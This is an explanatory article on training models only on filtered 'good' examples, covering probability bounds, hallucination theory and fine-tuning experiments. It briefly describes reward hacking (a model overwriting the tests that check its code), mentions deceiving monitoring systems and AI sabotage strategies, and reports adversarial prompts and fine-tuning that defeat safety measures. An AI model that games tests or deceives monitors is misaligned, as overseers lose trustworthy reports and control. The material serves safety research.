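# Training Only on Good Examples: How Restricting the Training Data Shapes a Model's Behaviour

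## What it means to train only on examples with a chosen property

A machine-learning system learns most of its behaviour from examples, such as text for a language model, captioned pictures for an image generator, or recordings of human drivers for a self-driving car. Its developers choose those examples, and a simple way to aim for good behaviour is to choose only good ones. For example, developers remove pornography from an image generator's training data and train robots only on demonstrations that succeeded. They hope that a system with nothing bad to imitate will do nothing bad. Whether this hope is justified depends first on what it means for such a system to imitate its examples.

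### Imitating a distribution

Given an input, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, such as a text, an image or an action, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the outputs in the examples become more probable. The source of the examples, real or notional, is called the *training distribution*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the first stage of training a language model as what statisticians call density estimation, in which the model comes to approximate the distribution of text in a large corpus.

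Suppose a shop wants to train a model to answer customers' letters, using an archive of past letters and the replies its staff sent. In the archive, 100 letters complain of a late parcel, and each got one of three replies. Fifty replies apologised and promised to investigate, thirty thanked the customer and gave a new delivery date, and twenty told the customer to stop complaining. The usual training objective scores a model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the replies actually sent. A model that gives the three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores −1.03. Shifting 0.1 of probability from the rude reply to the apology lowers the score to −1.08. The score is highest when the probabilities match the archive's frequencies, so training pushes the model towards being rude to one in five customers who complain of a late parcel.

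Now the shop deletes the twenty rude replies, together with the letters they answered, and trains on the other eighty. The best-scoring probabilities become 50/80, or 0.625, for the apology and 30/80, or 0.375, for the new date, with nothing left for rudeness. This is *restriction*: changing the training distribution so that every example, or nearly every one, has a chosen *property*, here politeness. The rule, classifier or human judgement that sorts the examples is the *filter*. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the general form of the same sum:

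p(y | x) = b(y | x) · v(y, x) / Z(x)

Here b is the probability of output y for input x before filtering, v is 1 if the output passes the filter and 0 if it fails, and Z is the share of outputs that pass, which is 0.8 in the shop example. The ratio of the apology to the new date is still five to three, as it was in the full archive. Of all the distributions that contain only passing outputs, the filtered distribution is the closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

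The formula describes a target that a trained model only approaches. Real customers rarely send the same letter twice, so the model has to apply what it learned from some letters to others. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of data.

Filtering examples by their outputs can also change which inputs remain. If the staff were rude mostly to abusive customers, deleting the rude replies removes most of the abusive letters too, and the model gets little training on the letters that are hardest to answer politely. The filter has then reduced the training set's *coverage*, which is how well its inputs represent those the model receives in use.

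### Where developers restrict

A developer can restrict the data at any stage of a large language model's training. The first stage, *pretraining*, is a long run on broad data. Some developers then add *midtraining*, a stage on chosen documents. Nearly all finish with post-training, which includes *fine-tuning* on a smaller set of examples and often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

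Developers now commonly filter data before pretraining. The company Reflection filtered sexual and similar material out of its corpus and removed sensitive personal information before pretraining its open-weight language model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Image developers use similar filters. *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on a model for generating and editing images, describes admitting only pictures with a "not safe for work" score of at most 0.1. That limit is the same in all four stages of training, while the limit on watermarks tightens from 0.5 in the first stage to 0.05 in the last. The developers evidently wanted to exclude unsuitable content from the start but were willing to leave visual polish until later stages.

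Language-model filters are often cruder. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most remove only a small amount of harmful text, by blocking certain web addresses or explicit profanity, and that a few recent experiments have tested training on safe examples alone. It is hard to establish how much the largest closed developers filter. The researcher Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that they are "incredibly secretive" about it, although OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge, among other harmful content, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model.

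Filtering at this scale can greatly reduce coverage. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a filter on picture shape, brightness and watermarks kept 513 million of 1.18 billion records. The model trained on the smaller set did worse overall, and its score for drawing legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers dropped the filter, which may have removed bright pages and posters along with poor photographs. Reflection's team likewise found that a common set of web-text rules, at its usual settings, would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the mathematics, code and science text they had selected from the web.

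In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) argue that with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their result concerns general performance, so it leaves open whether a filter makes outputs safer or more honest. But a developer who filters for such a property cannot count on the filter to improve general performance as well.

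Another form of restriction keeps only successful demonstrations. In *behaviour cloning*, a developer trains a system to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations, and an obvious precaution is to discard recordings of failures, such as a robot dropping a cup or a car leaving the road. Reflection filtered text similarly for midtraining on command-line problems, keeping only questions from online communities that had an accepted answer.

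Developers can also generate the good examples with the model itself. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, they sample many answers, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune on them. Reflection began one branch of Beam's post-training this way, using an earlier version's attempts that the team had filtered for correctness and quality. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the method's target is exactly the distribution in the formula above, with the starting model as b. The pass rate, Z, therefore limits what the method can do. If the model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries and a developer samples a hundred answers, about nine times in ten none will pass, and the problem will drop out of the training set.

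In reinforcement learning, restrictions on the training data usually target *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task's test by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. For example, a model told to write working code may overwrite the tests that check the code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses the word *screening* for excluding from training any attempt that a monitor flags. This restriction is looser than the others because honest failures stay in the training data with low scores, and the model still learns from them.

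### What restriction is not

Wong and colleagues compare screening with penalising, the more familiar choice of leaving the flagged attempt in and lowering its reward. Reflection penalised. When a judge model flagged one of Beam's solutions as a hack, the team set its correctness score to zero, the same score as a failed attempt. Because the training method compares attempts at the same task, a zero makes that kind of attempt less probable. Restricting the data doesn't penalise anything directly, and nothing in the shop's eighty polite replies marks rudeness as wrong. A rude reply becomes less probable only because the probabilities must sum to one and the training objective assigns all of it to the polite replies. This applies only to the letters in the archive, and the objective doesn't specify how the model should answer a letter unlike any of them.

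A developer can also keep the bad examples, label each example as good or bad, and prompt the model with the good label when it is in use. This method, called *conditional training*, trains the model on the examples that restriction would remove.

Training only on chosen examples differs from unlearning, which tries to remove material that a model has already learned. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog that it tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data because unlearning methods struggle to remove such knowledge fully without harming other abilities.

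Fine-tuning blurs the line between leaving bad examples out of training and removing their influence later. A chatbot fine-tuned only on polite replies has usually been pretrained on much of the web, including insults, so the restriction covers only one stage of training. It may change what the model tends to do while leaving it fully able to produce an insult. A claim that a system was "trained only on good examples" therefore means little unless it specifies the stage of training.

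### Kinds of property

Politeness is a property of a single reply, whereas balance between men and women is a property of a whole set of replies. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) drew this distinction in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In their example, every text a model writes should be about sport, which they call a pointwise requirement, and half of the texts should mention a female character, which they call a distributional requirement.

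A filter that looks at examples one at a time can enforce the sport requirement by deleting every text that fails it, but it cannot enforce the fifty per cent requirement, because no single text can violate that. The solution is to weight the texts differently. If a fifth of the source texts mention a female character, giving those texts four times the weight of the others brings their share to one half without deleting any. Restriction in the strict sense works for pointwise properties, and it can change distributional ones that nobody was monitoring, as when the shop's filter made abusive letters rarer.

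Some properties depend only on the output, but others also depend on the input, so the filter v in the formula takes both y and x. "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" is a polite answer to almost any letter, but it is correct only for some parcels. Whether a refusal is acceptable also depends on the input. When Reflection's team prepared safety examples for fine-tuning, they used a judge model to discard answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, so the same refusal could be kept after one request and discarded after another.

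A property of the output alone can survive on strange inputs that the model handles badly in every other way, while a property that depends on the input requires the model to get something right about that input. A model that sends every customer the same apology stays polite however odd the letter, but no single delivery date is right for every customer. Abstaining is the closest thing to a safe constant answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, if abstaining does not count as one. Such a model is also useless. Even politeness depends partly on the input, since cheerful thanks are an insult in reply to a letter about a death.

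### Unfamiliar inputs

An input is *out of distribution* when it is of a kind that was rare or absent in training. This is a matter of degree. A new complaint about a late parcel is barely out of distribution, even if no customer has used those exact words. A complaint about a product the shop has only just begun to sell is a little further from the training data, and a solicitor's threat is further still. A letter in Finnish may be on a familiar subject but in an unfamiliar language. With a single measured quantity, such as temperature, an engineer can say how far a reading lies outside the range of the data. Text and images vary in so many respects that researchers have no agreed way to measure this distance, and two people can reasonably disagree about whether a given test was out of distribution.

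An input may be unfamiliar because a customer makes a new kind of request, such as the solicitor's threat, or because it combines things that appear only separately in the archive. For example, the archive might hold many letters about late parcels and many about bereavements, but none about a wreath that arrived after the funeral.

The system's own actions can also create unfamiliar situations. Suppose the model's first reply promises a refund that the shop does not offer, and the customer writes back to claim it. No clerk ever made that promise, so the archive contains no letter like the customer's second one. Similarly, if a car trained on recordings of careful drivers drifts onto the verge, it has few examples to draw on because careful drivers seldom went there. These problems can arise even if customers write as they always have and the roads never change.

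Developers who filter training data usually add other safeguards. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* lists data filtering among the safeguards on an image generator, but still assumes that such models can produce harmful content on request, so Microsoft also filters users' prompts and the finished pictures. These extra filters are sensible, but they leave open whether restricting the training examples biases a model's outputs towards the chosen property, how strongly it does so, under what conditions the bias holds, and what breaks it.

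## The argument from good examples to good outputs, and what can be proved

The case for restriction is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every training example has the property.
2. The model fits the training distribution closely.
3. The inputs that the model receives in use resemble the training inputs.
4. So the model's outputs will almost always have the property.

All eighty of the shop's remaining replies are polite, the model reproduces their pattern, and next month's letters look like last year's, so next month's replies should be polite too. The conclusion follows once somebody puts numbers on "closely", "resemble" and "almost always", and how reassuring it is depends on those numbers.

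The argument appeals partly because the developer never has to define the property. A manager who could not write down the rules of politeness can still sort polite letters from impolite ones. *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, makes a general case for this approach. ("Alignment" here means getting an AI system to do what some chosen person or group wants.) The essay starts from the observation that models learn what is in their data, and that training on one thing does not "magically" produce another. The author argues that a developer can therefore solve any single alignment problem by building a dataset of the wanted behaviour. The third premise does not much worry the author. Varied data push a network towards a general solution, so a cleaning robot trained in Los Angeles will plausibly manage in New York, and developers can fix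 the failures that do occur with new data. The author conjectures that much further from the training data, behaviour is "essentially random or undirected", which would make a purposeful catastrophe unlikely.

The essay also recommends safeguards around the model, including a detector that pauses it on unfamiliar inputs. It acknowledges that a model trained on two tasks can combine them in surprising ways, that good enough data may cost too much in some fields, and that extremely capable systems remain an open challenge. It also recommends that the dataset cover what the model should not do as well as what it should, which goes beyond restriction, since restriction only removes bad examples. The conjecture about randomness offers limited reassurance, because undirected behaviour can still be dangerous, as random steering on a motorway would be. But premises one to three, the core of the case,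 have a proof and don't depend on that conjecture.

### A bound on bad outputs

Let P be the distribution of outputs in the training data and Q the distribution that the trained model produces. Suppose that P gives bad outputs a probability of exactly zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as Q gives less probability to outputs that P produces often. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Bad outputs contribute nothing to the sum, because P never produces them, so the sum runs over good outputs only. The average of a logarithm can never exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

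−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [Q(y) / P(y)] ≤ ln Σ Q(y) ≤ ln (1 − β)

where β is the total probability that the model gives to bad outputs. Rearranging gives the guarantee:

β ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(P‖Q))

If the model is within 0.01 nats of the polite replies, at most 1 per cent of its replies are rude. The same proof works for any property that every training example has. The bound weakens only slightly if the filter lets through a few rude replies. If one training reply in a thousand is rude and the model is still within 0.01 nats of the data, a similar calculation gives a maximum rudeness rate of about 1.35 per cent.

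No one can improve the bound without assuming more. If a model keeps the five-to-three ratio of apologies to new dates but is rude once in a hundred letters, it diverges from the data by −ln 0.99, or just over 0.01 nats, and the bound equals its true rate of rudeness. A model that is never rude but sends the two polite replies equally often diverges by 0.03 nats. The bound then allows 3 per cent rudeness, although the true rate is zero, because the divergence includes harmless changes in the ratio of polite replies as well as harmful outputs.

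The bound weakens as outputs get longer, because a language model writes one token at a time and the divergences of successive choices add up. At 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 10 nats, and the bound then guarantees only that at most 99.995 per cent of answers are bad. To guarantee at most 1 per cent at that length, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.00002 nats per token. Nearly all of the 10 nats may come from choices between synonyms, in which case the answers are fine, but the divergence alone isn't enough to tell.

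Developers also cannot determine the divergence from a training run. The loss they measure is the divergence plus the entropy of the data, which is the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face, and nobody knows the entropy of polite correspondence. If the loss on a fixed set of test data falls by 0.01 nats, the divergence has fallen by about the same amount, but its starting level is unknown. So the bound shows that the argument is sound and identifies the quantity that matters, but developers cannot use it to certify any particular model.

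The same arithmetic shows that ordinary training discourages bad outputs only weakly, because they raise the loss only by taking probability away from good ones. Eliminating a 1 per cent rate of rudeness lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per letter, while correcting an even split between the two polite replies to the proper five to three lowers it by 0.03. If a model lacks the capacity for both, training favours the second. The loss also doesn't depend on how severe a bad output is, so a 1 per cent chance of a curt sentence raises it exactly as much as the same chance of a threat.

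### Rare kinds of input

When there are many different inputs, the divergence is an average over them, weighted by how often each occurs in training, so it can be low even if the model fails on almost every input of a rare kind. Suppose that abusive letters make up 0.1 per cent of the shop's filtered archive. A model with an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent might fail on one letter in a thousand of every kind, or it might answer every ordinary letter politely and every abusive letter rudely. Similarly, if the average divergence is 0.01 nats, it could be 10 nats on the abusive letters and zero on the rest, which is again enough for a failure rate of 99.995 per cent on the abusive letters.

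If abusive letters then rise to 5 per cent of the post, the second model's failure rate also rises to 5 per cent, although the model has not changed. In general, the failure rate in use is at most r times the failure rate in training, where r is the largest factor by which any kind of input is more common in use than in training. In this example r is 50. If some kind of input appears in use but not in training, r is infinite and there is no guarantee. This bound is one way to make the third premise exact. The premise is demanding because it has to hold for every kind of input on which the model might behave differently, including kinds nobody has thought to list.

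Filtering can make the premise false even if customers don't change. If deleting the rude replies cuts abusive letters from 2 per cent of the archive to 0.1 per cent, r is 20 from the model's first day of use. The model can also raise r when its mistakes provoke letters that careful clerks never had to answer. An ordinary test may not expose the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 letters from the filtered archive contains one abusive letter on average and, more than a third of the time, none.

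### Learning from valid examples alone

So far we have taken P as given. A real learner has only a finite sample of good examples, which doesn't show where the boundary between good and bad lies. In 1967 Mark Gold modelled this problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, which here means any set of strings, from a known list of candidates. It shows the learner strings from that language one at a time, in any order, but every string must eventually appear. After each string the learner names a candidate, and it wins if from some point onwards its answer is always right. The learner never sees a string from outside the language and is never told whether a guess was correct. Gold proved that no learner can guarantee a win in general, even when the candidates are the regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

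Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, retell the proof with whole numbers in place of strings. The candidates include "every number from 0 up", "every number from −1 up" and so on, along with "all numbers". The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting up until the learner answers "from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the right answer. Then the adversary shows −1 and counts up again until the learner answers "from −1 up". If the adversary repeats this for ever with −2, −3 and so on, it shows every whole number, positive and negative, so the right answer is "all numbers", but the learner never settles on it.

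They then changed the task so that the learner only has to produce a valid string it has not yet seen, rather than name the language. They proved that a single algorithm then eventually succeeds for every countable list of candidates, whatever order the adversary chooses. In the game with numbers, the next number above the largest one shown is always valid, because it belongs to every candidate that fits. Or suppose the two candidates are all strings and all even-length strings. After seeing any number of even-length strings, a learner still can't be sure which is the true language, but another even-length string is valid either way.

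*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general algorithm. The algorithm keeps a chain of candidate languages, each consistent with all the examples so far and contained in the one before, and draws its output from the narrowest candidate it has reached. After enough examples, the chain includes the true language. Every later candidate is a subset of the true language, so the outputs are valid.

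This is encouraging for training only on good examples, because a learner can produce good outputs without ever finding the boundary between good and bad. But when the list of candidate languages is infinite, the theorem gives no number of examples after which the outputs are safe, and the learner gets no signal when it reaches that point. The theorem also assumes that the true language is on the list and that the learner can check any string against any candidate. Neural networks are not trained this way, so the theorem shows only that the task is possible in principle.

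As the algorithm moves along its chain, it may draw from narrower and narrower subsets of the true language, so its outputs stay valid but become less representative. In the shop, the equivalent is a model that replies "Thank you for your letter" whatever the customer wrote. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to repeat a narrow range of outputs, and they asked whether every method must trade validity against breadth. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) took up this question. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

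Ordinary likelihood training favours breadth, and Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) show how badly that can turn out in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*. They consider a model that can only spread its probability evenly over a rectangle. Suppose the valid points form an L, made of two strips one unit wide along two sides of a ten-by-ten square. The L covers 19 of the square's 100 units. Likelihood training must give some probability to every example, so it picks the smallest rectangle that contains them all, which is the whole square. As a result, 81 per cent of the model's outputs are invalid, even though every training point was valid. The divergence is ln(100/19), or 1.66 nats, and the bound derived above gives exactly 81 per cent. A rectangle covering only one strip would produce no invalid points, but it would incur an infinite penalty for giving the other strip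 zero probability.

The same lesson holds for language, though less tidily. For decades the standard language model was the trigram, which chooses each word from the two before it. One fitted to the Wall Street Journal produced financial gibberish, though the articles themselves presumably made sense. Kalai and colleagues prove that a trigram model must be wrong at least half the time when it completes "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind", if the two prompts are equally common. The model chooses the next word from "out of" alone, so it cannot use the pronoun, and better data would not help.

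Hanneke and colleagues propose adding an *invalidity oracle* to the good examples, which the learner can query to find out whether an output is unacceptable. For mathematical formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting language, the compiler can serve as the oracle; for prose, it might be a human rater. They also cap the loss, so that a model can ignore some valid examples to avoid generating invalid ones. They compare the learner with the best model in the family that produces no invalid outputs. If the learner must return a member of that family, the number of queries it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even with unlimited computing time, but a polynomial number is enough if it may return a distribution from outside the family.

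This does not contradict the result of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, whose learner has the truth among its candidates and can be arbitrarily narrow in what it generates. Hanneke's learner may not have the truth among its candidates, and it can't be arbitrarily narrow because it must do nearly as well as the best valid model on the examples it was given. A developer training a large network on filtered data is usually somewhere between these settings. The network is far more flexible than a rectangle, but nobody can show that it can represent the true distribution, and a chatbot that says very little has little commercial value.

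### Why true examples do not guarantee true statements

It is hard to make a model's outputs true by restricting its training data, because a sentence's form doesn't reveal whether it is true. "Her birthday is 4 April" and "Her birthday is 5 April" look equally plausible. In their central theorem, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on error from this difficulty, which holds even when every training example is true.

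They divide plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and set up a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can sit the test: it classes a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

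Here δ measures *miscalibration*. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the frequency of those texts in the data.

The proof is short. A model misclassifies an error only if it assigns that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it misclassifies cannot exceed the probability that it generates an error. It misclassifies a valid text if it assigns that text a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the total probability it assigns to misclassified valid texts is at most |V|/|E|. If these texts make up a large part of the data, a calibrated model must assign a similarly large total probability to texts at or below the threshold, and nearly all of that probability must be on errors.

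A model that has read nothing about a person's birthday can do no better than give each of 365 dates an equal probability. The true date's probability, 1/365, is then below the threshold of 1/364, so the model misclassifies half the test, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.7 per cent. The actual error rate is 364 in 365, which is consistent with this. The model's divergence from the true answer is ln 365, or 5.9 nats, and the earlier bound also gives 364 in 365. When a fact follows no pattern and the model never saw it, the second premise of the argument is false, however clean the training data is.

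The paper estimates how often this happens for such arbitrary facts. It uses the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. Facts seen once are used to estimate the chance of meeting a fact not seen at all, a method devised by Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only its first stage of training) should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms from this figure, and these are large for small datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model and 364 possible wrong answers per question, a singleton rate of 20 per cent guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 per cent after a million examples and 18 per cent after a hundred million.

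The result rests on three assumptions. First, the correct answers must be random and independent of one another, so the singleton bound doesn't cover spelling or arithmetic, where patterns let a model get unseen cases right. Second, prompts in use must follow the training distribution; according to the paper, results are likely to be worse if they don't. Third, the model must be calibrated. The argument for this is that if δ were not near zero, rescaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold would lower the loss, so ordinary training reduces δ. A published chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions is consistent with this argument, showing good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

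Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated as a model of its source text. A base model errs because it is trained to answer about as often as its sources did, whether or not it learned the fact. Most benchmarks reinforce this habit by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. The paper suggests stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would earn one, so guessing would raise the expected score only above that level of confidence.

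Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot remove them. They work in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where the rate of falsehood depends on how much of the truth the training data leave out. Their result relies heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which makes any new statement a random draw from a pool that is almost entirely false. This assumption fits strangers' birthdays well but sums poorly, since a model that has learned to add can state a true sum that nobody ever wrote down.

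*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites two further findings alongside this work. The first is a proof by Xu and others that no language model can agree with every computable truth on all inputs, whatever its training data. The proof doesn't show how often errors occur in practice. The second is experimental evidence that larger models' probabilities are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a model's probabilities already distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't, later training could in principle teach it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

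### Fine-tuning on true facts the model did not know

Fine-tuning a model on true answers can make its own answers less accurate. Several researchers, among them John Schulman and Leo Gao, had conjectured that training a model to state facts it did not learn in pretraining teaches it to make unsupported claims. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the model each question many times, with varying example questions in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly. Facts it never got right counted as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, all with correct answers but with different proportions of unknown facts.

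The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. With further training it learned them, and it began to miss test questions that it could have answered before. In a regression across the training runs, with a baseline test accuracy of 36.9%, fitting a dataset of only known facts added 7.3 percentage points, and fitting one of only unknown facts subtracted 8.3.

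A second experiment compared fine-tuning sets drawn from a single category each. All figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after full training | Questions the base model always got right, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
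| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Never answered correctly | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

In the last row, a model trained to completion only on true statements lost over two-fifths of the answers it had previously given every time. Gekhman and colleagues also kept seven types of question out of fine-tuning, and training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on those too, though less steeply. For example, learning where a place is located could make the model give a wrong answer about who founded a company. This counts against the claim in *Training on aligned data mostly solves alignment* that training on one thing does not cause a model to do another.

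The study used one model and short answers recalled from memory, which is a narrow base for general advice, but later work has found the same effect in other settings. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists studies that found it in long-form writing and in ordinary instruction data. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced it in models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Their main test model's accuracy on known facts held out of training rose to 93 per cent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high.

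Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the cause is a learned habit of answering without support. They invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the cause were a general habit of asserting unsupported facts, both kinds should do similar harm. But training on a million name-like places lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. In a finer comparison with 10,000 places of each kind, the loss grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented names came closer to those of real cities. They conclude that new facts overwrite similar old ones. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how much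 the two representations overlap.

This explains one kind of error but does not fully refute the original conjecture. Kaplan's experiment counts errors only on questions that the model used to answer correctly, so it measures forgetting and not how the model responds to questions whose answers it never knew. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and others, who found that a fine-tuned model responds to such questions by imitating the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. If those responses were confident, the model answers confidently. Forgetting and imitation could well occur at once.

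To protect old facts during fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from the output probabilities of a frozen copy saved early in the process, a technique called self-distillation. It cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training reduces the errors without filtering the whole dataset.

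Other remedies change the examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts prevented most of the harm from long training. They also tried keeping the questions about unknown facts and replacing the answers with "I don't know". In a dataset with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model trained on the original answers responded to every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent with long training. The model trained on the relabelled data answered a little over half the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right, however long it trained. Part of that gain comes from skipping hard questions.

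Both changes replace the property "true" with something closer to "true, and already learned by this model". A filter for that property has to check what the model has learned as well as what is true, so a dataset that suits one model may be harmful to another. A stricter filter isn't always better. Fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on facts it got right only some of the time gave better overall results than fine-tuning it on facts it always got right, because the model then recalled other half-learned facts more reliably.

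## Missing knowledge and missing tendencies

A model that has never read a stranger's birthday can only guess it, and will be wrong 364 times in 365. This is a defect when the goal is true statements, but it is useful to a developer who wants the model not to know something. Suppose the shop has a safe with a six-digit combination. If no training document contains the number, a customer can flatter, threaten or trick the model, and each guess will still have a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Rudeness is harder to keep out. A model fine-tuned on the eighty polite replies may never insult anyone in ordinary use, but it could well write an insult if a customer asks for a villain's lines in a school play.

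This model lacks *knowledge* of the combination. Its parameters don't contain the information, so no request can draw it out. With rudeness, it lacks only a *tendency*, because it can produce insults but gives them little probability. One way to tell the two apart is by how much information someone would have to add to get the output. A six-digit number takes about 20 bits, equivalent to 20 correct answers to yes-or-no questions. Rudeness takes roughly one bit, enough to select one of two manners the model can already produce.

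Restriction should therefore work better against knowledge than against tendencies, and best against detailed knowledge. A potter's glaze might depend on twelve settings, such as temperatures and proportions, with ten plausible values for each. That makes a trillion combinations, and a model that has never read the recipe will not guess the right one. But if general chemistry fixes eight of the settings, only 10,000 combinations remain, and a potter could narrow those down by testing. The protection comes from details that nobody can work out, and there are fewer of these when the model reasons better. A model needs no such details to be rude, and rudeness appears in every kind of document, whereas a rare recipe may appear in a few dozen, which a filter has some chance of finding.

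### Insults and lies

A stricter developer might also delete every insult from the pretraining data, but this would achieve less than it seems to. The model would still learn from farming manuals that pigs wallow in mud and from novels that people resent being compared to animals, and it would need little else to produce "your manager is a pig".

The experiments so far suggest the same thing. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a safety classifier to filter pretraining data, as one part of a larger method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models pretrained on data filtered for harmful text, and then fine-tuned for safety, were sometimes more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than unfiltered models with similar fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also ran their own attacks on some of Maini's models. The filtered models did not consistently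 resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour still made them misbehave.

Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it reliably. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is true for tendencies, which don't require precise information, but not for scientific facts, which a model learns from a small subset of documents. Their idea rests on a comparison of a few studies that differed in many ways besides what they filtered.

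Lying requires both knowledge and a tendency to contradict it. To lie about a late parcel, the shop's model needs to have information about where the parcel is and then write something else. Deleting every lie from the training data removes hardly any of this ability, because the shop wants the model to have the information, and a model that can write "your parcel has left our warehouse" can also write that it hasn't. Withholding the information would remove the ability completely, since the model could then be wrong about where the parcel is but couldn't lie about it. No shop would want to make its model honest this way, because the model also couldn't tell customers where their parcels are.

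Elaborate deception may depend more on knowledge. Misleading a particular monitoring system, for example, requires knowing how that system works. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, propose removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI systems. They think this might make models less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it. There is better reason to expect the loss of capability than the change in inclination.

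### Removing a body of facts

The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* concerns missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect models with published parameters, which anyone can fine-tune. Safeguards added to such models after pretraining rarely last, and existing ones fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps. The team tested whether a model would resist fine-tuning for longer if it had never learned the biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge mainly with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

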